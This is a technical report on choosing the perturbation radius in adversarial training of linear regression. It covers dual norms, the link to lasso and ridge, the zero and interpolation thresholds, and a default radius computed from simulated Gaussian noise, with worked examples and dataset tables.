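# Choosing the perturbation radius in adversarial training from noise statistics

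## What does the perturbation radius do in adversarial training?

Adversarial training fits a predictive model so that small changes to its inputs do little damage to its predictions. Ordinary training minimizes the model's errors on a set of examples, while adversarial training minimizes its errors after each example's input is shifted in the direction that hurts the model most. The perturbation radius limits the size of this shift, since an unlimited shift could ruin any model that uses its inputs. This report writes the radius as δ, but it is often written ε or called "the perturbation budget" elsewhere. Whoever trains the model has to choose δ beforehand. At δ = 0 the method is ordinary training, and as δ grows the model relies less on its inputs.

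The method comes from work on image classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed every pixel of an image by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raised the model's error. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of 0.25 per pixel made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the images. Training on images altered this way helped considerably, and *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) still describes the approach as among the most effective defences.

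### The min-max problem

The standard formulation, from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), nests one optimisation inside another. The inner problem is the attack, which finds the allowed shift that makes the model's loss (the measure of error) on an example as large as possible. The outer problem is to find the model parameters that make this worst-case loss as small as possible. The set of allowed shifts represents how much power the attacker has. If the worst-case loss at some input is small, no allowed shift can fool the model there, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one.

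For a neural network the inner problem has no exact solution that anyone can compute in reasonable time, so practitioners approximate it by taking repeated small steps that increase the loss and pulling the result back inside the allowed set. For a linear model one can solve it with pen and paper. This is the main reason why the theory of choosing δ is furthest along for linear regression, where the problem reads

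min over β of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖Δxᵢ‖ ≤ δ of (yᵢ − (xᵢ + Δxᵢ)ᵀβ)²

n is the number of training examples, xᵢ is the list of p input values for example i, yᵢ is its outcome, and β holds one coefficient per input. The prediction xᵢᵀβ multiplies each input by its coefficient and adds the results. Each example gets its own shift Δxᵢ, the same radius δ limits every shift, and the outcomes are unchanged.

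### The attack norm and its dual

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of a list of numbers. The norm used to measure the shift is called the attack norm. Most papers use either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute entry, or the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length. A shift of (0.1, −0.1) has size 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm and about 0.14 in the ℓ2 norm, so a radius is meaningful only when the norm is specified.

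The radius also means little without the scale of the inputs. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) calls an attack small when its size is far below the average norm of a data point. Converting every input from metres to centimetres multiplies the equivalent radius by 100. Because the same δ applies to all the inputs, it makes sense to put them on a common scale first.

The dual norm of β, written ‖β‖∗, measures how far a shift in the input can move the prediction. It is the largest value of Δxᵀβ over all shifts Δx of size at most one. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each entry of the input can move by a full unit independently of the others. The most damaging shift therefore moves every entry by one unit along the sign of its coefficient, which changes the prediction by the sum of the absolute coefficients, so the dual of ℓ∞ is the ℓ1 norm. An ℓ2 limit instead restricts the Euclidean length of the whole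 shift. The most damaging shift then points along β and changes the prediction by the Euclidean length of β, so the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

The gap between the two can be large. Take a hundred coefficients of 0.1 each. Their ℓ1 norm is 10 and their ℓ2 norm is 1, so at δ = 0.1 an ℓ∞ attack moves the prediction by 1 and an ℓ2 attack moves it by only 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the fragility of image classifiers along these lines: a great many imperceptible changes add up to one big change in the output. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, take the idea to its limit with m weak inputs that each carry a coefficient of 1/√m. As m grows, the ordinary prediction error, 1/m, goes to zero, while the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients is √m and the error under an ℓ∞ attack grows without bound. (Their construction holds the Euclidean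 length of the inputs constant, so individual entries shrink as m rises and a fixed ℓ∞ radius becomes a harsher and harsher attack. Some of the effect comes from that.)

### Noise, overfitting and the usual remedies

Theory about δ requires an assumption about how the data are generated, usually the linear model y = Xβ* + ε. The matrix X has one row of inputs per example, β* holds the true coefficients, and ε is noise, the part of the outcomes y that the inputs do not account for. The analyst observes X and y but not β* or ε.

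Training error is the mean squared difference between outcomes and predictions on the examples used for fitting. Test error is the same quantity on new examples from the same source, and is usually what people care about. A model overfits when its coefficients fit the noise in the training data, which lowers the training error and raises the test error. A linear model with at least as many coefficients as examples can usually reproduce every training outcome exactly, including the noise, so a training error of zero is not evidence that it will predict new outcomes well.

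The classical remedy, regularisation, penalises large coefficients. Lasso minimises the training error plus λ times the sum of absolute coefficients. It tends to set many coefficients exactly to zero, so it selects inputs as well as shrinking their effects. Ridge regression minimises the training error plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients, which shrinks them all but seldom to exactly zero. The analyst must choose λ in both methods, and a bad value makes the model overfit or underfit.

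Cross-validation is the common way to choose λ. The analyst divides the data into, say, five parts, fits the model on four of them, and scores it on the fifth, rotating until every part has been used once for scoring. The analyst repeats this for each candidate λ and picks the one with the best average score. This requires many fits, and Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) warn in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* that the scores may be unreliable on small datasets.

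### The closed form

Adversarial training of a linear model turns out to be a close relative of lasso and ridge. To see this, take one example and write e = y − xᵀβ for its residual, the gap between outcome and prediction. A shift Δx changes the prediction by r = Δxᵀβ, so the residual becomes e − r. By the definition of the dual norm (mathematicians know this step as Hölder's inequality), r cannot leave the interval from −δ‖β‖∗ to δ‖β‖∗, and some allowed shift reaches each end of it. A search over shifts in p dimensions has become a search over a single number: make (e − r)² as large as possible with r in that interval. The function is an upward-opening parabola in r, so its maximum lies at an end, namely the one whose sign is opposite to that of e. There the absolute residual is |e| + δ‖β‖∗. Squaring it and averaging over the data gives

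(1/n) Σᵢ (|yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ| + δ‖β‖∗)²

as the quantity to minimise. Ribeiro and Schön set out the proof in this form for the whole family of ℓp norms. The inner maximisation has gone and what remains is convex in β, which means that it has no false minima and standard solvers can find the true one. The same duality gives a closed form for logistic regression, the linear method for yes-or-no outcomes, and *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) starts its analysis from it.

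As an example of the formula, let x = (1, 2), β = (0.5, −1) and y = 1. The prediction is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, the residual is 2.5 and the ordinary squared loss is 6.25. Suppose the inputs can shift within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The prediction is already too low, so the worst shift lowers it further. The first input falls to 0.9, because its coefficient is positive, and the second rises to 2.1, because its coefficient is negative. The new prediction is 0.45 − 2.1 = −1.65, the residual is 2.65 and the loss is 7.0225. The formula gives the same loss without a search for the worst shift, since ‖β‖₁ = 1.5 and (2.5 + 0.1 × 1.5)² = 7.0225.

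An ℓ2 attack of the same radius would raise the loss to about 6.82. If each input instead moved up or down by 0.1, independently and with equal probability, the average loss would be 6.2625, barely above its starting value, because most of the random changes cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same contrast in a neural network, where training with random pixel noise left the error on attacked digits at 86% or more.

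The formula also shows how the radius affects the choice of coefficients. On this example, (0, −0.75) and (0.5, −1) both predict −1.5, so their ordinary loss is the same, 6.25, and least squares does not distinguish between them. But the ℓ1 norm of (0, −0.75) is half as large, so its worst-case loss is lower, about 6.63, and ℓ∞-adversarial training favours it. It has the smallest ℓ1 norm of all the coefficient vectors with this prediction, and it drops the first input. An ℓ2 radius would instead favour (−0.3, −0.6), which has the smallest Euclidean length and keeps both inputs, much as ridge regression tends to keep inputs that lasso drops.

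The resemblance also appears on real data. In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) fitted lasso and ℓ∞-adversarial training to records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten baseline measurements each, over a wide range of λ and δ. Both methods drove coefficients to exactly zero, and plots of the coefficients against regularisation strength looked much alike. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the same data, describes the two sets of curves as almost indistinguishable.

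This follows from multiplying out the square, which shows that the objective equals the training error, plus 2δ‖β‖∗ times the mean absolute residual, plus δ²‖β‖∗². If every column of X averages zero, all the outcomes are positive, and the coefficients are small enough that each prediction stays below its outcome, then the mean absolute residual equals the mean outcome for every such β. The objective is then the training error plus a penalty that increases with ‖β‖∗. Its minimiser is a lasso solution for some λ if the attack norm is ℓ∞, and a ridge solution for some λ if it is ℓ2.

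These conditions are rather narrow (many analysts would also centre the outcomes, which then cannot all be positive). Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the equivalence approximately holds in large samples when the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero. No formula gives the λ that matches a given δ. Outside the special case, the mean absolute residual varies with the fit, so the penalty per unit of coefficient depends on the size of the errors, whereas in lasso it is fixed in advance.

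So one should not reuse one method's values for the other. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a radius of 0.25 worked well, but even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong for an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer and kept the training error above 5%.

### An expected attack, or a regulariser

People choose δ for two different reasons, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

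One use of the radius is to describe an attack that the deployed model may face. The number then comes from knowledge about the attacker or the measuring equipment, and depends little on the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that digital images with 8 bits per pixel discard anything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. They justified a much larger radius for MNIST because each pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink", and people can easily read the altered digits. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) likewise treats the radius as a measure of the adversary's power, and studies how much ordinary accuracy a model loses in exchange for accuracy under attack. A radius chosen this way need not change when more training data arrive, because the extra data do not weaken the attacker.

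The other reason for adversarial training is to regularise a model that will only ever see clean inputs. Nobody is going to tamper with the blood measurements of the diabetes patients, for example. In this setting, δ keeps the coefficients from fitting noise, as λ does in lasso, and its right value depends on the data, particularly the number of examples. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) advise reducing the radius as the sample grows when the aim is clean accuracy, and holding it fixed when the aim is defence.

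Perhaps the two purposes were conflated because a single radius can serve both. In the MNIST experiments, adversarial training cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9% and the error on untouched digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, but one radius is not guaranteed to improve both. Even when defence is the only aim, training at the radius one expects to face is only a convention. In some of the 2023 experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, a different training radius gave better results. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that the perturbation sizes used for training and for checking robustness typically match but need not. It adds that, as far as its authors knew, earlier work on such trees had picked these sizes arbitrarily for each dataset.

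Rules based on noise statistics serve the second purpose. In a finite sample, pure noise always correlates slightly with the inputs by chance, and an unregularized fit assigns coefficients to these chance correlations. The rules simulate noise, measure how strongly it correlates with the given inputs, and set the radius to a high percentile of the results. The calculation doesn't model an attacker, so it doesn't show whether the resulting δ would also protect against a real one.

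## What happens when the radius is very small or very large?

In linear regression, δ changes the fitted model only within a limited range, so a rule for choosing δ matters only there. Above a certain radius, every coefficient is zero and the predictions don't depend on the inputs. If there are more inputs than examples, the model also has a lower limit, below which it fits every training outcome exactly, including the noise, and reducing δ further changes nothing. X and y are enough to compute both limits. Between them, the coefficients are usually close to those of lasso or ridge regression.

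### The zero threshold

The zero threshold is the smallest radius at which setting all coefficients to zero is optimal. Ribeiro and colleagues proved in 2023 that it equals

‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁

Each entry of the vector Xᵀy is the sum, over examples, of one input times the outcome. The numerator is the attack norm of this vector, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute outcomes. All inputs contribute to the numerator under an ℓ2 attack, but only the input most strongly associated with the outcomes does under an ℓ∞ attack. The default radius is based on the same formula, with simulated noise in place of y.

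The proof uses subgradients, which extend the idea of a slope to convex functions with kinks. A subgradient at a point is the slope of any line (or plane) that touches the graph there and never rises above it. For example, |b| has a kink at b = 0, where its subgradients are all the numbers from −1 to 1. A convex function has its minimum at a point exactly when zero is one of its subgradients there.

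The average of (|yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ| + δ‖β‖∗)² is minimised at β = 0 exactly when zero is a subgradient there. Near β = 0, the absolute residual |yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ| has gradient −sign(yᵢ)xᵢ if yᵢ is nonzero.

The dual norm is not differentiable at zero. A vector z is a subgradient there if zᵀβ ≤ ‖β‖∗ for every β, which holds exactly when the attack norm of z is at most 1.

The chain rule for the square multiplies these slopes by twice the value of the bracket, which is |yᵢ| at β = 0. Example i therefore contributes 2|yᵢ|(−sign(yᵢ)xᵢ + δz), which equals −2yᵢxᵢ + 2δ|yᵢ|z. (If yᵢ = 0 the residual has a kink too, but the factor |yᵢ| removes it.) Averaging over the examples gives all the subgradients at zero:

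(2/n)(−Xᵀy + δ‖y‖₁z), for any z with ‖z‖ ≤ 1

This is zero only if z = Xᵀy / (δ‖y‖₁). That z is allowed exactly when its attack norm is at most 1, that is, when δ ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁, which proves both directions.

Moving the coefficients slightly away from zero lets the model use the association between inputs and outcomes, but it also gives the adversary something to exploit. Both effects are proportional to the size of the step, so the larger effect determines whether the step helps, however small the step is.

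Lasso also has a threshold at which all coefficients become zero, for the same reason. When the training error is the mean squared error, this threshold is λ = (2/n)‖Xᵀy‖∞. Ridge regression has no such threshold because its squared penalty is flat at zero, so moving the coefficients slightly away from zero adds almost no penalty. As λ grows, the ridge coefficient vector shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, unless Xᵀy = 0.

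### A path for one input

A small example shows what happens on the way to zero. Suppose two data points each have a single input equal to 1, and their outcomes are 1 and 3. The model predicts β for both, and least squares sets β = 2.

For β between 1 and 3 the absolute residuals are β − 1 and 3 − β, so the objective is

½[((1 + δ)β − 1)² + (3 − (1 − δ)β)²]

Setting the derivative to zero gives β = (2 − δ)/(1 + δ²). The coefficient β is 2 at δ = 0, about 1.73 at δ = 0.2 and 1.2 at δ = 0.5. It falls to 1 when δ² + δ = 1, at δ ≈ 0.618.

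Below β = 1 the first residual changes sign, and the objective becomes

½[(1 − (1 − δ)β)² + (3 − (1 − δ)β)²]

When δ is less than 1, this falls as β rises from 0 to 1, so no β below 1 does better than β = 1. The coefficient therefore stays at 1 from δ ≈ 0.618 to δ = 1. At δ = 1 the terms in β cancel, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally good. For larger δ, the only solution is β = 0. The formula for the zero threshold gives the same cutoff, |1 + 3| / (1 + 3) = 1.

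On these data, the lasso coefficient is 2 − λ/2, which falls linearly to zero at λ = 4, and the ridge coefficient is 2/(1 + λ). Neither stays at 1 over a range of λ, whereas the adversarial training coefficient stays at 1 over a range of δ because β = 1 fits the first example exactly. If the coefficient drops slightly and leaves a residual of size t, ordinary squared loss on that example rises by only t². The adversarial loss rises from δ² to roughly δ² + 2δ(1 − δ)t, because the worst-case error gains t from the residual and loses only δt from the smaller coefficient. For small t, this linear increase is much larger than t², and as δ grows it disappears only when δ reaches 1.

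### The interpolation threshold

With more inputs than examples, the same effect can hold all the residuals at zero at once. A model that fits every training outcome exactly is said to interpolate the data. If the rows of X are linearly independent and p > n, infinitely many coefficient vectors interpolate the data. Their residuals are zero, so the adversarial objective reduces to δ²‖β‖∗², and the minimum-norm interpolator, which has the smallest dual norm, minimizes it among them. We write β̂ for this interpolator and N for its dual norm.

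The interpolation threshold is the largest radius at which β̂ is optimal among all coefficient vectors, including those that leave some error. To state it, Ribeiro and colleagues use a second optimisation problem, the dual of the search for β̂:

maximise αᵀy over α, subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1

The solution α̂ has one number per example, and the maximum equals N. Each α̂ᵢ measures how fast the smallest possible norm grows as outcome yᵢ grows, so a large |α̂ᵢ| marks an example that is expensive to fit. The theorem is that β̂ minimises the adversarial objective if and only if δ is positive and at most

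1 / (n‖α̂‖∞)

The most expensive example therefore sets the threshold.

One half of the theorem has a short proof. Take any β, with residuals e = y − Xβ. Since ‖Xᵀα̂‖ ≤ 1, the norm ‖β‖∗ is at least α̂ᵀXβ. This equals α̂ᵀy − α̂ᵀe, which is at least N − ‖α̂‖∞‖e‖₁. So a total residual of ‖e‖₁ can lower the norm by at most ‖α̂‖∞‖e‖₁. Also, the mean of a set of squares is never less than the square of the mean, so the objective is at least (‖e‖₁/n + δ‖β‖∗)². Putting the two together, the bracket is at least

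δN + ‖e‖₁(1/n − δ‖α̂‖∞)

If δ is at or below the threshold, the second term cannot be negative, so the objective is at least δ²N². β̂ attains this bound.

Ribeiro and colleagues prove the other half using subgradients again. At β̂ every residual is zero, so the slope of each absolute residual can take any value between −1 and 1. To cancel the norm's contribution to the subgradient, the slope for example i must have size nδ|α̂ᵢ|. Above the threshold, this size exceeds 1 for at least one example, so β̂ cannot be a minimum.

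Suppose two examples have inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and outcomes 1 and 3. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the minimum-norm interpolator is (1, 3, 0), α̂ is (1, 1), the interpolation threshold is 0.5 and the zero threshold is 3/4. The model changes only between these two radii. Under an ℓ2 attack, the interpolation and zero thresholds are about 0.53 and 0.79.

Computing the threshold exactly means solving the dual problem. Ribeiro and colleagues also give bounds that avoid this, based on the singular values of X, which describe how much X stretches vectors in different directions. If σ₁ is the largest singular value and σₙ the smallest, the threshold for ℓ∞ attacks lies between σₙ/(n√p) and √p·σ₁/n. The upper bound is at least p times the lower one, so these are useful only as a rough check. In 2022 Ribeiro and colleagues stated that adversarial training interpolates whenever δ is below the smallest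 nonzero entry of X in absolute value. This earlier estimate is unreliable, because in the example above that entry is 1, yet the model stops interpolating at about half that radius and is zero well before δ reaches 1.

### Abrupt transitions

Lasso and ridge regression also approach minimum-norm interpolators, but only as λ goes to zero. (With p > n, the lasso solution may not be unique.) At any positive λ, leaving tiny residuals reduces the penalty by more than it increases the squared error, so some error always remains. Adversarial training reaches interpolation at a positive radius and continues to interpolate as the radius shrinks further.

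Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with n = 60 examples and p = 200 inputs. They drew the inputs and the noise from standard normal distributions, fitted all four methods over a wide range of δ and λ, and repeated the experiment five times. As regularisation weakened, the training error of lasso and ridge declined gradually, while that of both forms of adversarial training dropped suddenly to zero at the radius the theorem predicts. They found the same agreement in four other settings, including one with real genetic data.

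The genetic data cover 504 lines of wheat. In the 2022 version of the experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a measured plant trait from the genome, training on 252 lines and testing on the other 252. With 16,000 genetic inputs, the training error of adversarial training again fell abruptly, and from then on the model interpolated the training data up to numerical precision.

The jump is easiest to see with a single example. Let y = 1, let x have Euclidean length 1, and consider an ℓ2 attack. The best β points along x, so β = ax for some scalar a. The square root of the objective is |1 − a| + δ|a|, which is linear with slope δ − 1 between a = 0 and a = 1. If δ is below 1, the minimum is at a = 1, where the model interpolates. If δ is above 1, the minimum is at a = 0. The two thresholds therefore coincide at δ = 1, and the model goes directly from a perfect fit to no fit.

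With more examples there is a gap between the thresholds, but it can be narrow. Suppose that the rows of X are orthogonal and equally long, which is nearly true of independent random inputs when p is much larger than n. For ℓ2 attacks, the two formulas then imply that the ratio of the zero threshold to the interpolation threshold equals the largest absolute outcome divided by the mean absolute outcome. For 60 normally distributed outcomes this ratio is typically about three. A search over values of δ that are a factor of ten apart could therefore easily skip all the useful values between the thresholds, going straight from a model that interpolates the training data to one with all coefficients zero.

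Both thresholds also depend on the number of inputs, p. In the orthogonal case they are proportional to the length of the rows, which grows like √p when the inputs are standardised. In simulations with n = 60, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the interpolation threshold rose as they added inputs. A fixed δ that regularises sensibly with a few hundred inputs can therefore do no more than select the smallest-norm interpolating solution when there are a few thousand.

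How much harm a radius below the threshold does depends on the data. On the wheat data with 1,000 inputs, lasso and ℓ∞-adversarial training at their best settings made much better predictions for new plants than the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm. With more inputs, the three performed about equally well, so a radius below the threshold would have done little harm.

With more examples than inputs, a linear model normally can't fit noisy outcomes exactly, so there is no interpolation threshold. As δ goes to zero, the coefficients approach the least-squares solution, as in the one-input example.

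Exact zeros also affect computation. Ribeiro and colleagues solve the ℓ∞ problem by repeating a weighted ridge regression whose weights involve dividing by the current residuals and coefficients. Adversarial training often makes some of these exactly zero, so the method adds a tiny constant, 10⁻²⁰ in their experiments, to keep the weights finite.

### Why the paths follow lasso and ridge

The adversarial penalty depends on both the mean absolute residual and ‖β‖∗, while the lasso and ridge penalties depend on β only through its norm. The methods' paths (the coefficients traced out as δ or λ varies) therefore agree when the mean absolute residual does not change the direction in which the penalty moves β.

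Ribeiro and colleagues give a condition under which the adversarial training solution lies exactly on the lasso path for an ℓ∞ attack and on the ridge path for an ℓ2 attack. The condition is that no residual is zero at the solution and Xᵀs = 0, where s is the vector of the residuals' signs. Near the solution, the mean absolute residual is (1/n)sᵀy − (1/n)(Xᵀs)ᵀβ, so when Xᵀs = 0, small changes in β leave it unchanged.

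The special case of centred inputs and positive outcomes from the previous section meets this condition, because all the signs are +1 and Xᵀs adds up each column of X, giving zero for centred inputs. That case also requires every prediction to stay below its outcome, which is guaranteed if ‖β‖∗ is below the smallest yᵢ/‖xᵢ‖.

In the one-input example, the coefficient could pause at 1 because the input was uncentred, even though the outcomes were positive. If the input instead takes the values 1 and −1, with outcomes 3 and 1, the coefficient is (1 − 2δ)/(1 + δ²). It declines smoothly from 1 at δ = 0 to 0 at δ = 0.5, without pausing.

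The diabetes data have positive outcomes and normalised inputs, so the condition holds for part of the path. Ribeiro and colleagues marked the stretch where every prediction is smaller in absolute value than its outcome. The lasso and ℓ∞-adversarial curves were also extremely similar outside that stretch, so the condition cannot fully explain the similarity.

The rest of the argument relies on symmetry. If the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, multiplying them by random signs leaves their distribution unchanged, so Xᵀs/n should approach zero as the sample grows. This argument seems incomplete. It works if the signs are unrelated to the inputs, but when δ is large, the coefficients are too small, so the residuals still contain part of the signal and their signs depend on the inputs.

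For normally distributed inputs and noise there is a better argument. *Robust Linear Regression* gives the expected squared error under attack as

E + 2√(2/π)·δ‖β‖∗√E + δ²‖β‖∗²

where E is the ordinary expected squared error. The mean absolute residual has become √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the root-mean-square residual. The whole expression now depends on β only through E and ‖β‖∗, and it increases with both. The best β must therefore have the lowest E of all vectors whose norm is no larger, and the vectors with that property are the ones on the lasso path (for ℓ∞) or the ridge path (for ℓ2). With unlimited normal data the match is exact at every radius. Perhaps the diabetes curves agree so well because the residuals there keep a roughly constant shape along the path, though nobody seems to have checked this.

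The methods still move along the shared path at different speeds. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, worked out the ℓ2 case for normal inputs and an attack error measured against noiseless outcomes. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the best coefficients are the true ones for δ up to √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and zero for δ from √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 upwards. In between they follow the ridge path exactly, and at δ = 1 they are half their true size. The equivalent ridge parameter goes from zero to infinity while δ increases by less than 60%. (Noise in the outcomes removes the lower threshold, because the mean absolute residual no longer has a kink at the true coefficients, and any positive radius then shrinks them.)

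Setting λ = δ² roughly converts the radius δ into a penalty strength. *Robust Linear Regression* shows that a squared dual-norm penalty with this λ comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error under attack, whatever the attack norm. For ℓ2 attacks, this penalty gives ridge regression. The excess error can be noticeable. In the noiseless setting of Xing and colleagues with δ = 0.5, the true coefficients minimize the error under attack, while the penalty with λ = 0.25 shrinks them by a fifth and raises that error by about 31%.

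The difference in speed also shows up in the diabetes data. Ribeiro and colleagues computed the ridge and ℓ2-adversarial paths at 200 values of the parameter, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The ridge coefficients decayed slowly towards zero as λ grew. The ℓ2-adversarial coefficients were similar over much of the path, then all dropped to zero near δ = 0.32.

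## How is a radius computed from simulated noise?

We can compute the zero threshold, ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁, when y is random noise unrelated to the inputs. The default radius is large enough to keep every coefficient at zero for 95% of these noise vectors.

### The algorithm

In their 2024 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues define the default radius as the 95th percentile of ‖Xᵀε‖ / ‖ε‖₁, where ε is a vector of standard Gaussian noise. The calculation goes as follows:

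1. Standardise the inputs by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Draw a vector ε of n independent numbers from the standard normal distribution.
3. Compute the noise ratio. Multiply each column of X by ε entry by entry and add up the products, take the attack norm of the p sums, and divide by the sum of the absolute values of ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 1,000.
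5. Take the value that 95% of the ratios do not exceed, and train the model once with this value as δ.

The outcomes y do not enter at any step. The radius depends only on the inputs, the attack norm and the chosen percentile.

Step 1 is a convention, since the formula works for any X, but skipping it can do harm. Under an ℓ∞ attack, a column with a hundred times the spread of the others would almost always supply the largest sum. That column alone would then determine the radius, which would be large enough to remove every other input from the model. The accompanying code library, *Adversarial training in linear models* (antonior92), standardises the inputs in its diabetes example and uses the default radius unless the user supplies one.

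A small example has four data points and two inputs with the values (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), which are already standardised. If the first draw is ε = (0.5, −1.0, 0.8, 0.3), the sum for the first input is 0.5 − 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.3 = −1.6, and the sum for the second is 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 2.0. The absolute values of ε add up to 2.6. The noise ratio is therefore 2.0/2.6 ≈ 0.77 for an ℓ∞ attack and √(1.6² + 2.0²)/2.6 ≈ 0.99 for an ℓ2 attack.

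For a single input, the ratio is |Σᵢ xᵢεᵢ| / Σᵢ |εᵢ|. It is the absolute value of a weighted average of the input's values, with random signs and random weights |εᵢ|. The ratio therefore has the same units as the input, as a perturbation radius should. On standardised inputs, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.17 lets the adversary move each value by up to about a sixth of its standard deviation.

### What the 95% refers to

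Suppose the outcomes are pure Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, so y = σε. The factor σ cancels from the zero threshold, which then has exactly the distribution that the algorithm simulates. With probability 95%, the threshold is at or below the default radius and all fitted coefficients are zero; otherwise, at least one is nonzero. Apart from simulation error, these probabilities hold for any X and any number of examples.

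For ℓ∞ attacks with standardised inputs and centred, roughly normal outcomes, the zero threshold is about 1.25 times the largest absolute correlation between any input and the outcome, because the mean absolute outcome is about 0.80 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Comparing this threshold with the default radius therefore amounts to testing, at the 5% level, whether any input is related to the outcome. For a dataset the size of the diabetes data, with 442 examples and 10 inputs, the critical correlation would be about 0.13 if the inputs were uncorrelated.

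A test of this kind can easily miss weak effects. If only one input matters and its true correlation with the outcome is 0.1, its correlation in a sample of 442 exceeds 0.13 only about a quarter of the time, so the model would leave out that input in most samples.

The 95% also doesn't apply to which coefficients are nonzero when the outcome depends on some of the inputs. An irrelevant input can enter the model because it is correlated with a relevant one, and therefore with the outcome. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 attack does hardly any selection, because the coefficients are generally all nonzero at radii below the zero threshold.

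There is also no reason to expect the default radius to give the lowest prediction error, since the algorithm never measures prediction error. The best radius for prediction depends on the signal as well as the noise, and it may be well below the default when many inputs each have a small effect. In *Quantile universal threshold for model selection*, Giacobino, Sardy and colleagues (2015) point out that the best penalty for identifying the right inputs often differs from the best one for prediction, and that models aimed at prediction are typically more complex.

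### How large the radius is

A normal approximation gives the size of the radius without simulation. The squares in a standardised column add up to n, so the column's dot product with ε is normal with standard deviation √n. The mean of |εᵢ| is √(2/π), so ‖ε‖₁ is close to n√(2/π). Each input therefore contributes the dot product divided by ‖ε‖₁, which is about √(π/(2n)) times a standard normal variable.

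For an ℓ∞ attack only the largest contribution counts. If the columns are uncorrelated,

δ ≈ √(π/(2n)) · q

where q is the 95% quantile of the largest of p independent absolute normals. All p of them stay below q with probability 95%, so each one must do so with probability 0.95^(1/p). For p = 10 this is 0.9949, which gives q ≈ 2.80. With n = 442 the first factor is 0.0596, and the radius is about 0.167.

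For an ℓ2 attack, the squared contributions add up. The sum of the squares of p independent standard normals has a chi-squared distribution, whose 95% quantile is 18.3 for p = 10. Multiplying its square root, 4.28, by 0.0596 gives a radius of about 0.255.

The table shows the same approximation for five of the datasets on which Ribeiro and colleagues tested the default radius, calculated as if each dataset's columns were uncorrelated.

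| Dataset | Examples | Inputs | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution and mortality | 60 | 15 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Diabetes | 442 | 10 | 0.167 | 0.255 |
| US crime | 1,994 | 127 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Diamond prices | 54,000 | 9 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Wheat genomes | 504 | 55,067 | 0.27 | 13 |

The ℓ∞ radius grows slowly with the number of inputs. The quantile q is 2.80 for 10 inputs, 4.05 for 1,000 and 4.9 for the 55,067 genetic inputs of the wheat data. The ℓ2 radius grows roughly like √p. A radius of 13 is much larger than 0.27, but it is less than 6% of the typical Euclidean length of a data point with 55,067 standardised inputs, which is about 235. In the diabetes data, a radius of 0.255 is about 8% of the typical length.

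The choice of percentile has a modest effect on the radius. With 10 inputs, using the 99th percentile instead of the 95th raises the ℓ∞ radius by about 17%. Using the median instead of the 95th lowers it by about a third, but the model would then fit something to pure noise half the time.

### Correlation, centring and the shape of the noise

Correlation between columns lowers the ℓ∞ radius and raises the ℓ2 radius. In the extreme case, all ten inputs of the diabetes-sized example are copies of one another. The largest of ten identical numbers is that number, so q falls to 1.96, the value for a single input, and the ℓ∞ radius falls from 0.167 to about 0.117. The ℓ2 norm is √10 times the single value, and because the copies no longer average out, the ℓ2 radius rises from 0.255 to about 0.37.

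For ℓ∞ attacks, the approximation is always largest when the inputs are uncorrelated, because by Šidák's inequality a set of normal variables is least likely to stay within given bounds when the variables are independent. The diabetes inputs include six blood serum measurements, which are probably correlated, so the simulated ℓ∞ radius should be somewhat below 0.167 and the ℓ2 radius above 0.255. In the wheat data, neighbouring positions in the genome tend to be correlated, so the ℓ∞ radius could be well below the 0.27 in the table. The simulation accounts for these correlations automatically because it uses the actual columns.

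Centring is easier to get wrong. The simulated noise has a mean of zero, but the outcomes may not. Suppose the inputs are centred and the outcomes are a constant plus noise. The constant drops out of Xᵀy, since each column of X sums to zero, but it still inflates ‖y‖₁. If the mean of the outcomes is twice their standard deviation, ‖y‖₁ is about 2.5 times as large as it would be after centring, and the zero threshold shrinks by the same factor. The default radius is then far larger than the 5% level requires.

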